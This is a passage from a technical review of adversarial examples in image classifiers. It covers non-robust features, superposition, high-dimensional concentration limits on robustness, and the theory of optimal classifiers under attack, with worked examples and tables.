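Here, tilting the boundary removes more than nine-tenths of the errors on clean data, whereas in the earlier example it gained nothing. Regularisation strong enough to straighten the boundary would therefore reduce accuracy, and more training data would still produce a tilted boundary.

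Ilyas and colleagues' formal definition doesn't distinguish these cases. Nakkiran objects that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural data. In the two-point example near the start, x₂ is zero on every natural input, so x₁ + 10x₂ equals x₁ on those inputs, but an attacker can reverse its sign by moving x₂ by slightly more than 0.1. The definition therefore counts x₁ + 10x₂ as a useful, non-robust feature, although the x₂ term that makes it fragile carries no information. The relabelling experiment does distinguish the two cases. An attack on this feature would mostly change x₂, and a network that learned to rely on x₂ could only guess on natural inputs.

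The data view therefore doesn't refute the claim that a better boundary exists. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training uses a fragile feature even though another boundary is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The view does challenge the hope that better-regularised ordinary training would find such a boundary, since nothing in that training pushes a model to drop a feature that helps it classify correctly. Whether dropping the feature must reduce accuracy on real photographs is a separate question.

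### Features that share neurons

Superposition could also make a boundary lean. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features must then share directions, so changing one also affects the readings of others.

Suppose a network has to pick whichever of four classes, A, B, C or D, has the most evidence, but its hidden layer has only two dimensions. It can store A and C as opposite directions along one axis and B and D along the other. If a, b, c and d are the amounts of evidence for each class, the score for A is a − c and the score for B is b − d. With a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and nothing for C or D, the network correctly picks A. An attacker who raises c to 0.2 lowers A's score to 0.4, and the network picks B, although A still has the most evidence. With four dimensions, the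 attacker would have to raise b above a to get B picked, which would make B the correct answer.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on tasks of this kind. A standard attack found changes that closely matched those predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

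They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Whether it is even sufficient depends on how the classes are arranged. Three classes stored in two dimensions at angles of 120° overlap, but each class's score is 1.5 times its own evidence minus half the total evidence, so the class with the most evidence always has the highest score.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network to two or ten dimensions. They then compared the overlaps between classes with the effect of attacks on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. But with two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten scores, so raising one score and lowering another leaves little freedom in how the other eight change. The strong correlation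 is therefore unsurprising, and it describes the form of the attack, not how small a change is enough to fool the network.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link in both directions. In toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features stored per dimension, and adversarial training reduced that number. For ImageNet networks, Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly by training sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders' errors were smaller for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But a network that had stopped using fragile patterns would also have fewer features to rebuild, so Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts the same result. Gorton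 and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real network.

They also suggest that superposition explains the relabelling experiment, because the attacker's changes would be mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another. If so, the fragility comes partly from the network and not only from the data, since a network with room to store the same features separately could use them safely. In the four-class example, the boundary between A and B depends partly on evidence for C, which does not help distinguish A from B but is not fitted noise either.

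Overlap between the final class directions can't be the main cause on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks often have hundreds of dimensions for ten classes and are still easy to fool. Features in earlier layers may overlap much more, but testing that requires a reliable way to identify them.

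## Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

The explanations so far concern the boundaries that training produces. Several theorems cover every possible boundary and suggest that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, though most assume that the data are spread evenly, as over a sphere or in a Gaussian cloud. Researchers who measured how photographs are spread found much weaker limits on robustness, which leave room for classifiers far more robust than current ones.

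### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in d = 500 dimensions. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every point correctly.

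They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors using a gradient attack that never leaves the starting sphere, so the true class stays the same. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

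A simpler network shows how such errors can escape testing. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its boundary is an ellipsoid, the set of points where

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

and z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points it met this condition and had no adversarial examples at all. After training on one million points it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of its coefficients were out of range. A typical point has its squared length spread over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can shift the length onto the axes where the coefficients are too large.

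### Why a tiny error rate is enough

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for any classifier on the inner sphere. If it misclassifies a share μ of the sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. It is 2.33 for 99% and 4.75 for 99.9999%. With d = 500, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10 if the error rate is 1%, and at most 0.21 if it is one in a million. Doubling the distance therefore requires an error rate about 10,000 times lower. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

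The formula comes from finding the error region of a given area that is farthest, on average, from random points on the sphere. That region is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond some line of latitude. Scattering the errors puts more points close to an error. Replacing one cap that covers 1% of the sphere with two 0.5% caps at opposite poles reduces the average distance from 0.10 to 0.08.

On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface extends only 11 degrees from the pole, and the average distance to it is about 1.37 times the radius. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator. On a sphere of radius 1, any one coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√500 ≈ 0.045. A cap must therefore extend down to a height of 0.10 above the equator to contain 1% of the surface, which puts its edge a short distance from nearly every other point.

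Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this problem, with up to 29 million parameters, and all of them came close to the limit. The first network fell somewhat short of it. It made no errors on 10 million points of the inner sphere, so its error rate there was probably below 3 in 10 million, and the formula allows an average distance of at least 0.22 for error rates that low.

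### Beyond the sphere

This result relies on isoperimetry, the property that any set with a non-negligible share of the probability lies close to almost every point. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the same consequence follows in any space with this property.

To prove this, suppose that 99.5% of all points lie within a distance b of any set that contains at least half of the probability, and that a classifier has an error rate of 1%. If at least half of all points were farther than b from every error, 99.5% of points would lie within b of that half. Errors make up 1% of points, so at least one error would lie within b of that half, which is a contradiction. More than half of all points must therefore lie within b of an error. By the first assumption, 99.5% of all points lie within b of this larger group, and so within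 2b of an error.

Spheres, cubes, Gaussian distributions and lists of independent values all have this property. Suppose the 3,072 colour values of an image were independent, and a classifier had a 1% error rate. The theorem that Mahloujifar and colleagues use for this case would then imply that an attacker could fool the classifier on half of all images by replacing 128 values, and on 99% by replacing 168. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so the values are far from independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether photographs have the property.

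These results don't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) distinguishes them from limits that hold even for perfect classifiers. Other researchers derive some of those limits from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on the error rate. It assumes that the images of a class are not packed too densely. For images in the cube of all possible colour values, let U be the highest density of a class relative to an even spread over the cube. If the classifier gives that class at most half of the cube, then the share of its images that are misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of the boundary is at least

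1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If a class fills half of the cube evenly, U is 2, and the formula implies that at least 99.9% of its images are within a distance of 1. Two random points in the cube are typically 22.6 apart. But if every colour value in a class stayed within half of its range, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no information about attacks shorter than about 18.

The low-density assumption also rules out classes that are far apart. On the sphere in 500 dimensions, two classes that each cover a tenth of the surface can be at most about 0.11 apart. Even if each covers only a billionth, the gap can't be much more than 0.5. Where the classes nearly touch, a small change to an input can alter its true class. Petersen and Zech's definition excludes such changes, but the theorem and robust accuracy both count them.

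For L∞ budgets, which many experiments use, the limit is weaker still. Suppose two classes differ only in whether one colour value is above or below 0.5. A change of 8/255 can move only 6% of the points in the cube across that boundary, no matter how many other values there are.

Shafahi and colleagues also show that adding pixels does not necessarily tighten the limit. They enlarge handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. A classifier for the large images can average each block and then use the best classifier for small images. Averaging shrinks the L2 length of an attacker's change by at least a factor of b, so the attacker needs a change b times as long. The L2 length of the image also grows by a factor of b. Tanay and Griffin saw the same scaling in their linear classifiers.

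In experiments, ordinary training did produce networks that were easier to fool on enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the training. With adversarial training, the attack length needed grew roughly in proportion to b. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072, and found the CIFAR-10 networks much easier to fool. They suggest that photographs are more varied than digits and so have a stricter limit, but comparing trained networks can't show whether the cause is a stricter limit or a harder learning problem.

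### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the assumption about density with one about how images arise. They suppose that a generator turns k independent normal random numbers into an image, and that its Lipschitz constant is L, so that the image changes by at most L times the change in those numbers. If no class has more than half of the images, then for any classifier, perfect or not, the share of images within a distance η of the boundary is at least

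1 − 1.25 × exp(−η² / 2L²)

At η = 2L this is 83%. If the generator preserves distances, so that L is 1, a typical image has length about √k, so a change of length 2 is 20% of that length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000.

The theorem also shows that a classifier can be modified so that an attacker gains little by leaving the data manifold. The modified classifier first replaces its input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, then classifies that image. If an attacker moves a generated image by a distance r, the replacement is at most r from the altered image and so at most 2r from the original. Fooling this classifier therefore takes a perturbation at least half as large as the smallest one that succeeds while staying on the manifold.

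Fawzi and colleagues applied the limit to real data by training a generator with k = 100 on CIFAR-10. The limit implies that a change of 10% of an image's length is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. A change of only 0.02% was enough to fool an ordinary network that often, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. The limit may be too generous, because it relies on a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness, but a gap of 50 to 500 times leaves a lot of room for better boundaries.

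Fawzi and colleagues also apply the result in reverse. If people can still classify images correctly after larger changes than the limit allows, then no generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional can describe natural images accurately. A smooth generator changes a cat into a dog through a series of intermediate pictures, so its classes have no gap between them.

Isoperimetry can also apply to a network instead of its data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the isoperimetry of the set of rotations to prove that various convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. This helps explain why networks are vulnerable before training, but it does not rule out that training could produce a robust network.

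### Errors under random noise

Gaussian noise is one case in which a real experiment meets the assumptions exactly, because the experimenter adds the noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used it to predict the margin. Add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary is flat,

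margin = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image. An occasional error under visible noise therefore suggests that there is another error more than 20 times closer to the image.

Ford and colleagues tested this on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the formula's prediction. For one photograph of a panda, a network classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose boundaries were farther away than predicted.

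For curved boundaries, isoperimetry limits how far the noisy copies, rather than the original image, can be from an error. For any classifier, at least half of the copies lie within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error, where μ is the error rate on the copies. To keep half of the copies at σ = 0.1 more than 0.5 away from every error, a classifier would need an error rate under that noise below about 3 in 10 million. Present networks have far higher error rates. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 classified only 77.5% of new images correctly under the same noise.

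This means that robustness around noisy images requires reducing errors under noise almost to zero. The same doesn't follow for clean images. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits became more robust to small changes without getting better under noise, which contradicts the formula for a flat boundary. Errors under noise predict the margin well for many photograph classifiers, but they don't limit it.

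### Measuring the spread of real images

To estimate how much isoperimetry limits robustness on a real dataset, researchers look for an error region that contains a given share of the images but has few other images nearby. Each such region is evidence that a classifier with that error rate could, in principle, be at least that robust.

Gilmer and colleagues used PCA to construct an error region that is far, on average, from handwritten digits. They took the direction along which digits vary most and counted the 1% at one extreme as errors. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3.

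Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved a result that shows why such a region works so well. For Gaussian data and L2 changes, an error region with a share μ of the data grows, when the attacker has a budget ε, to at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/s)

where Φ is the normal distribution function and s is the standard deviation along the direction in which the data vary most. The number of dimensions doesn't appear.

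We can estimate the effect for CIFAR-10 from earlier figures. Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values has a standard deviation of 0.25. If these values were independent, s would be 0.25, and a budget of 0.5 would expand an error region from 5% of images to at least 64%. But Prach and Lampert found that the first 16 principal components hold about 72% of the variance, so the largest component holds at least 4.5% and s is at least 2.9. For Gaussian data with that spread, the error region that grows least would expand from 5% to 7%.

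Real images are not Gaussian, so Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched image data directly for error regions with few images near them. For L∞ budgets, they covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. For L2 budgets, they built the error region out of balls. They then counted the test images in the region or within the budget of it, and compared this count with results for networks that other studies had designed or trained to be robust.

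| Images and budget | Errors in the region, before → after attack | Errors of a trained network, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, L∞ 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| Digits, L2 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

For digits at an L∞ budget of 0.3, the network was already close to the best region found in the search. The gap was large in the other two cases. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.49, another region grew only from 5.14% to 5.83%, while Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network failed on every image at about the same budget.

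These figures are not the true limits, because a wider search might find better regions. Prescott and colleagues found much better ones by using flat boundaries. In a setting where the earlier method left about 82% of CIFAR-10 images out of the attacker's reach at 8/255, theirs left more than 93%. Networks have reached about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their robust error of 29% is close to the figure in the last row, but this does not show that they are near the true limit.

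Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the only reason image classifiers are vulnerable, and Prescott and colleagues conclude that it is not even the main one. The theorems explain why adversarial examples are common in idealised distributions, but they do not show that these examples are unavoidable for natural images. The measurements don't prove that a robust classifier is achievable, either. The region for digits corresponds to a classifier that misclassifies one extreme kind of digit and classifies all the others correctly, and nobody knows how to train such a classifier. The method also doesn't account for how close the classes are to one another, which could separately limit robustness.

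### Data confined to a small part of the space

Natural images can escape the theorems only if they are far from evenly spread. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved a precise version of this in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension or the budget grows.

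An image is safe only if it lies deeper than ε inside its class's region, and in high dimensions almost none of a region's volume is that deep. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and ε is 0.01, the safe part is a ball of radius 0.99. Its share of the volume is 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A classifier can be robust only if nearly all the images of the class lie in that part.

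Even if each class occupies a small set, a robust classifier may not exist, because two classes could occupy the same set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition, under which each class must lie almost entirely in its own set and few of its images may lie within 2ε of another class's set. A robust classifier then exists that assigns to each class its own set and a surrounding band of width ε. Resolving any overlaps between these regions adds few errors.

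They illustrate this on a sphere, where the earlier theorems seemed most discouraging. Points in one class are equally likely to be at any distance from a pole up to 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class becomes infinitely dense at the pole, so Shafahi and colleagues' limit gives no information about it.

Pal and colleagues put the boundary at the edge of the first class, but it can go much farther out. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the second class lies near the equator, about 1.57 from the pole. With the boundary at 0.8, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move no point of the first class across it, and fewer than one in a hundred million points of the second. The classifier misclassifies only the few points of the second class that lie within 0.8 of the pole. The isoperimetric theorems still apply, but these errors are so rare that the theorems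 allow almost all points to be far from them.

Because people classify photographs robustly, Pal and colleagues suggest that photographs are concentrated in this way. This supports the first condition for changes that don't affect how people classify the images. To find out whether photographs also meet the separation condition, researchers have to measure how far apart images of different classes are.

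## Which boundary makes the fewest errors under attack?

The theorems about high dimension limit how robust any boundary can be, but they don't identify the best one. For some simple distributions, researchers have worked out which boundary makes the fewest errors under attack. That boundary depends on the distribution, the norm and the attack budget, so a boundary can be called optimal only relative to all three.

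### The best classifier with and without an attacker

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1. Let p₀(x) be the probability density of class 0 at input x, multiplied by the share of inputs that belong to class 0, and define p₁(x) in the same way. The Bayes classifier outputs 1 wherever p₁(x) is larger than p₀(x) and 0 elsewhere, and it has the lowest possible error rate on unaltered inputs.

Now let A be the region where a classifier answers 1, and let A^ε be the set of all points within ε of A. An attacker can make the classifier wrong about a class 0 input if the input lies in A^ε, and about a class 1 input if it lies within ε of the region outside A. Therefore

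robust error = ∫ p₀(x) dx over A^ε + ∫ p₁(x) dx over (outside A)^ε

The adversarial Bayes classifier is the one whose region A minimizes this sum. We can't find it by choosing the best answer at each point separately, because changing the answer at one point affects every input within ε of it (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021, *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*).

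In an example from *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022), the classifier with the lowest ordinary error does not have the lowest robust error. Three classes on a line have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and centres at −2, 0 and 2. The outer classes each make up 35% of the inputs and the middle one 30%. The Bayes classifier assigns the interval from −0.92 to 0.92 to the middle class. It has an ordinary error of 20.5% and, at an attack budget of 0.5, a robust error of 39.9%. A classifier that cuts at zero and never chooses the middle class has a higher ordinary error, 31.6%, but a lower robust error at the same budget, 34.7%. The Bayes classifier does worse under attack because keeping the middle class requires two borders through dense data, and inputs on both sides of each border are open to attack.

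Keeping the middle class, with borders near ±0.88, gives fewer errors than dropping it up to an attack budget of about 0.35. Above that, the best boundary switches suddenly to one without the middle class.

### Two normally distributed classes

Dobriban and colleagues also found the exact optimum for two classes and L2 budgets. The classes have centres μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the class at μ makes up a share π of the inputs. If ε is smaller than the length of μ, the best classifier under attack uses the sign of

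(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) (x·μ) − ½ ln((1 − π)/π)

With ε = 0, this is the Bayes classifier.

The proof first shows that for every classifier, some linear classifier does at least as well both with and without an attacker. For normally distributed data, isoperimetry implies that among all regions with the same probability, a half-space has the fewest inputs within ε of it. We can therefore replace the region where the classifier is wrong about each class with a half-space of the same probability, without increasing the errors under attack. The two half-spaces may overlap, but they leave no gap, so we can trim them to meet at one flat boundary without adding errors.

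Attacking a flat boundary has the same effect as moving each class centre ε closer to it, so finding the boundary that makes the fewest errors under attack becomes an ordinary classification problem with a known solution.

Suppose the centres are at 2 and −2 on a line, the classes are equally common and the budget is 0.5. Both classifiers cut at zero, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict here. The ordinary error is 2.3%, and the robust error is 6.7%, the same as the ordinary error for centres at ±1.5.

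If the class at 2 is four times as common as the other, the Bayes classifier cuts at −0.35, on the side of the rarer class. The best cut under attack is farther in the same direction, at −0.46. Moving the cut there lowers the robust error from 5.08% to 4.98% but raises the ordinary error from 1.74% to 1.79%. No network, training method or amount of data can avoid this tiny trade-off.

The boundary changes much more when the data vary by different amounts in different directions. The earlier example of a useful tilt, in which a low-variance vertical coordinate helps to tell two classes apart, shows this. Linear classifiers are still optimal for balanced classes like these, by an earlier theorem that Dobriban and colleagues cite. Maximising the robust accuracy of a linear classifier gives these boundaries:

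| L2 budget | Tilt of the best boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89° | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | 69° | 89.5% | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 30° | 85.5% | 79.6% |

The best classifier still uses the fragile vertical coordinate at both nonzero budgets, but gives it less weight as the budget grows.

### A cut that moves farther than the attacker can

In one dimension, a simple condition narrows down where the best cut can be. Suppose a classifier answers 1 just to the left of a cut at b and 0 just to the right. Moving the cut slightly to the right protects class 1 inputs near b − ε, which the attacker could previously push across it. It also exposes class 0 inputs near b + ε. At the best cut these effects balance, so

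p₁(b − ε) = p₀(b + ε)

*Adversarial Classification* (García Trillos and Murray, 2020) derived this condition for small budgets. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) extended it to all budgets and used it to find the best classifiers for several distributions.

In one of Frank's examples, both classes are centred at zero but differ in spread. Suppose class 1 has a standard deviation of 1, class 0 has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are equally common. The Bayes classifier predicts class 1 between −1.36 and 1.36. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.5, the best classifier under attack predicts class 1 between −2.35 and 2.35, so each boundary moves outward by almost twice the attacker's budget.

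| Interval where the classifier answers 1 | Ordinary error | Robust error at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.36 to 1.36 | 33.9% | 51.9% |
| −2.35 to 2.35 | 38.9% | 45.5% |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than one that always gives the same answer, which is wrong half the time.

In most of Frank's other examples, the cuts move by at most ε. Frank proves that this is always possible in one dimension if every input has a definite label and the data fill an interval. People can label most photographs with certainty, but nobody has proved the same result for boundaries in high dimensions.

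### Is there always a best boundary, and only one?

Awasthi and colleagues proved that, for any norm, some classifier reaches the lowest possible robust error if at least one of the classes has a probability density. This needed proof because classifiers might have come ever closer to that error without any of them reaching it, as 1/x² approaches zero but never equals it. Data that lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold have no density, but Frank restates a theorem that doesn't require one.

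Awasthi and colleagues also show that we can choose the best classifier so that the region where it outputs 1 has no thin spikes or small islands: every point of the region belongs to a ball of radius ε that lies inside it. If part of the region is too narrow for such a ball, the attacker can already fool the classifier about every class 1 input there. Assigning that part to class 0 therefore adds no errors under attack and may protect some class 0 inputs.

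Several classifiers can tie for the lowest robust error, even when the Bayes classifier is unique. In another of Frank's examples, the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Class 1 makes up a quarter of the inputs to the left of zero and three-quarters of those to the right, so the Bayes classifier cuts at zero. At a budget of 0.3, every cut between −0.3 and 0.3 has the same robust error, 47.5%. The ordinary error is 25% for the cut at zero and 32.5% for the cuts at either end. A classifier with the lowest possible robust error could therefore be less accurate on clean data than another with the same robust error.

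Uniqueness also matters for training. The number of errors is too hard to minimise directly, so adversarial training minimises a smoother loss, which is usually convex as a function of the classifier's score. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proves that, for data with a density, driving a typical convex loss under attack to its minimum is guaranteed to minimise the robust error if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique. Two best classifiers count as the same here if every classifier in between is also a best one.

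For two normal distributions with the same spread, the best classifier is unique if the budget is less than half the distance between the centres. With centres at ±2, the budget must be below 2. Frank leaves open the question of when the best classifier is unique in high dimensions.

### How the boundary moves as the budget grows

García Trillos and Murray treat the best boundary as a surface that starts at the Bayes boundary and moves as the budget increases from zero. In one dimension, differentiating the balance condition gives its initial speed:

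speed = −(slope of p₀ + slope of p₁) / (slope of p₀ − slope of p₁)

The cut moves towards sparser data, because fewer inputs are then within the attacker's reach. It moves fastest where the two densities cross at a shallow angle, because changing the answer there reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. In the example with different spreads, the cut initially moves 1.67 units for each unit added to the attacker's budget. In the example with a ratio of 4 to 1, it moves only 0.17 units for each unit added.

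In higher dimensions, curvature has an effect too. Let p = p₀ + p₁, and measure slopes at right angles to the boundary, pointing out of the region where the classifier answers 1. The outward speed is then

−(slope of p + p × sum of the principal curvatures) / (slope of p₀ − slope of p₁)

García Trillos and Murray illustrate the curvature term with inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1. An input at distance r from the centre belongs to class 0 with probability r, so the Bayes boundary is a sphere of radius 0.5, or a circle in two dimensions. A band of width ε just outside the circle has more area than one just inside, so the attack exposes more class 0 inputs than class 1 inputs. Shrinking the circle reduces the total error under attack. At a budget of 0.05, the balance condition gives a radius of about 0.44.

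The curvature term is the one that appears when a surface moves so as to reduce its own area. García Trillos and Murray show that the boundary would start to move in the same way if we minimised

ordinary error + ε × boundary size

where each piece of the boundary counts in proportion to the density of the data there. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, use a version that is exact for every budget. It replaces the boundary's size with the share of inputs that are correctly classified but within ε of the boundary, divided by ε. As ε shrinks, this approaches the density-weighted size.

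Each stretch of boundary that passes through the data therefore adds errors under attack, so a shorter, smoother boundary tends to make fewer of them. Paiton and colleagues measured a flatter boundary after adversarial training, which is consistent with this.

The theory covers only small budgets. In one dimension, García Trillos and Murray prove that the moving cuts remain optimal while the budget is small enough, provided the densities are smooth and cross at a nonzero angle. In higher dimensions, their proof also assumes that the equation of motion has a smooth solution. The equation can't describe a region that splits or vanishes, as the middle class did in the three-class example.

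In high dimensions, a budget must be tiny to count as "small". In d dimensions, the radius of the sphere in the example above initially shrinks d − 1 times as fast as the budget grows. If that rate continued, a budget of only 0.0001 would reduce the radius by about 0.3 when d = 3,072.

Morris and Murray prove that the best boundary approaches the Bayes boundary as the attack budget ε goes to zero. Within any bounded region, no stray pieces of it can remain far away. They bound the distance between the two boundaries at a rate on the order of ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the input dimension, but expect the true rate to be ε. For CIFAR-10 images, where d is 3,072, reducing ε from 1 to 0.01 would shrink the bound on the distance by less than 0.2%.

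### Matching one class to the other

We can find the lowest possible robust error without finding the boundary that achieves it. Suppose an input from class 0 and an input from class 1 are no more than 2ε apart. The attacker can move both to their midpoint. The classifier can give only one answer there, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two.

If the classes are equally common, pairing up as many such inputs as possible gives a lower limit on the robust error of every classifier. García Trillos and Murray restate an earlier theorem that the best classifier reaches this limit:

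lowest robust error = ½ × the largest share of one class that we can match to the other within 2ε

This is an optimal-transport problem in which nothing may move farther than 2ε.

Suppose four equally likely inputs lie on a line, with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 1 and 10, and the budget is 0.6. The input at 1 is within 1.2 of both A inputs, but we can match it to only one of them. Half of each class therefore has a match, so the lowest robust error is a quarter. A classifier that cuts at 6 reaches this limit, since it gets only the input at 1 wrong.

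The two normal distributions at ±2 give the same result as before. Moving each class 0.5 towards the other makes them overlap by 13.4%, and the robust error is half of that, or 6.7%.

García Trillos and Murray extended the theorem to classes of unequal size by matching the whole distribution to a copy of itself with the labels swapped. They used the extended theorem to check that their moving boundaries are optimal, since no classifier can do better than one whose robust error equals the lower limit set by some matching. Researchers have calculated this limit for image datasets, where it is zero if images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart.

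### The boundary halfway between the classes

When the classes don't overlap, one natural candidate for the best boundary doesn't depend on the budget. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, suppose that each class lies on its own manifold. Their "decision axis" is the set of points equally close to two class manifolds and no closer to any other. For two circles of the same size side by side, it is the straight line midway between them.

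If the attack budget ε is smaller than the distance from the data to the halfway boundary, the classifier makes no errors under attack. But any other boundary that stays more than ε from all the data does equally well, so the halfway boundary is one of many optimal ones.

At larger budgets, the halfway boundary may not be optimal. For the four inputs on a line, it has cuts at 0.5, 1.5 and 6. It makes no errors at a budget of 0.4, but at 0.6 the attacker can cause errors on three of the four inputs. A boundary with a single cut at 6 makes only one error at that budget.

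The halfway boundary also depends on how we measure distance, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove for two concentric spheres. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, as in Gilmer and colleagues' experiment, the halfway boundary in the L2 norm is a sphere of radius 1.15, which is 0.15 from all the data. But the halfway boundary in the L∞ norm comes within an L2 distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere, and this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows.

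Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that, in general, no single boundary is the most robust in every norm. In their example, though, the spherical boundary of radius 1.15 has the largest possible margin in both L2 and L∞. The smallest L∞ distance between the two spheres it separates is 0.3/√500 ≈ 0.013, so no boundary can guarantee an L∞ margin of more than half that, which this one achieves. The only conflict is that other boundaries can have the same L∞ margin but a smaller L2 margin.

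For normally distributed classes, the best boundary against L∞ attacks can differ from the best boundary against L2 attacks. Dobriban and colleagues consider balanced classes with the same standard deviation in every direction. For an L∞ budget of ε, they find the best linear classifier's weights by shrinking each coordinate of the class centre towards zero by ε, so coordinates smaller than ε get no weight. For an L2 budget of any size, the best classifier weights each coordinate in proportion to its value in the class centre.

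Suppose there are 101 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The class averages are ±1 on one coordinate and ±0.1 on each of the other 100.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.2 | Robust accuracy, L∞ budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for L2: uses all 101 coordinates | 92.1% | 88.8% | 44.4% |
| Best for L∞: uses only the strong coordinate | 84.1% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

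An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can reverse all 100 weak coordinates at once, while one with an L2 budget of 0.2 can hardly affect them. The weak coordinates are therefore non-robust features under the L∞ attack but useful, robust features under the L2 attack.

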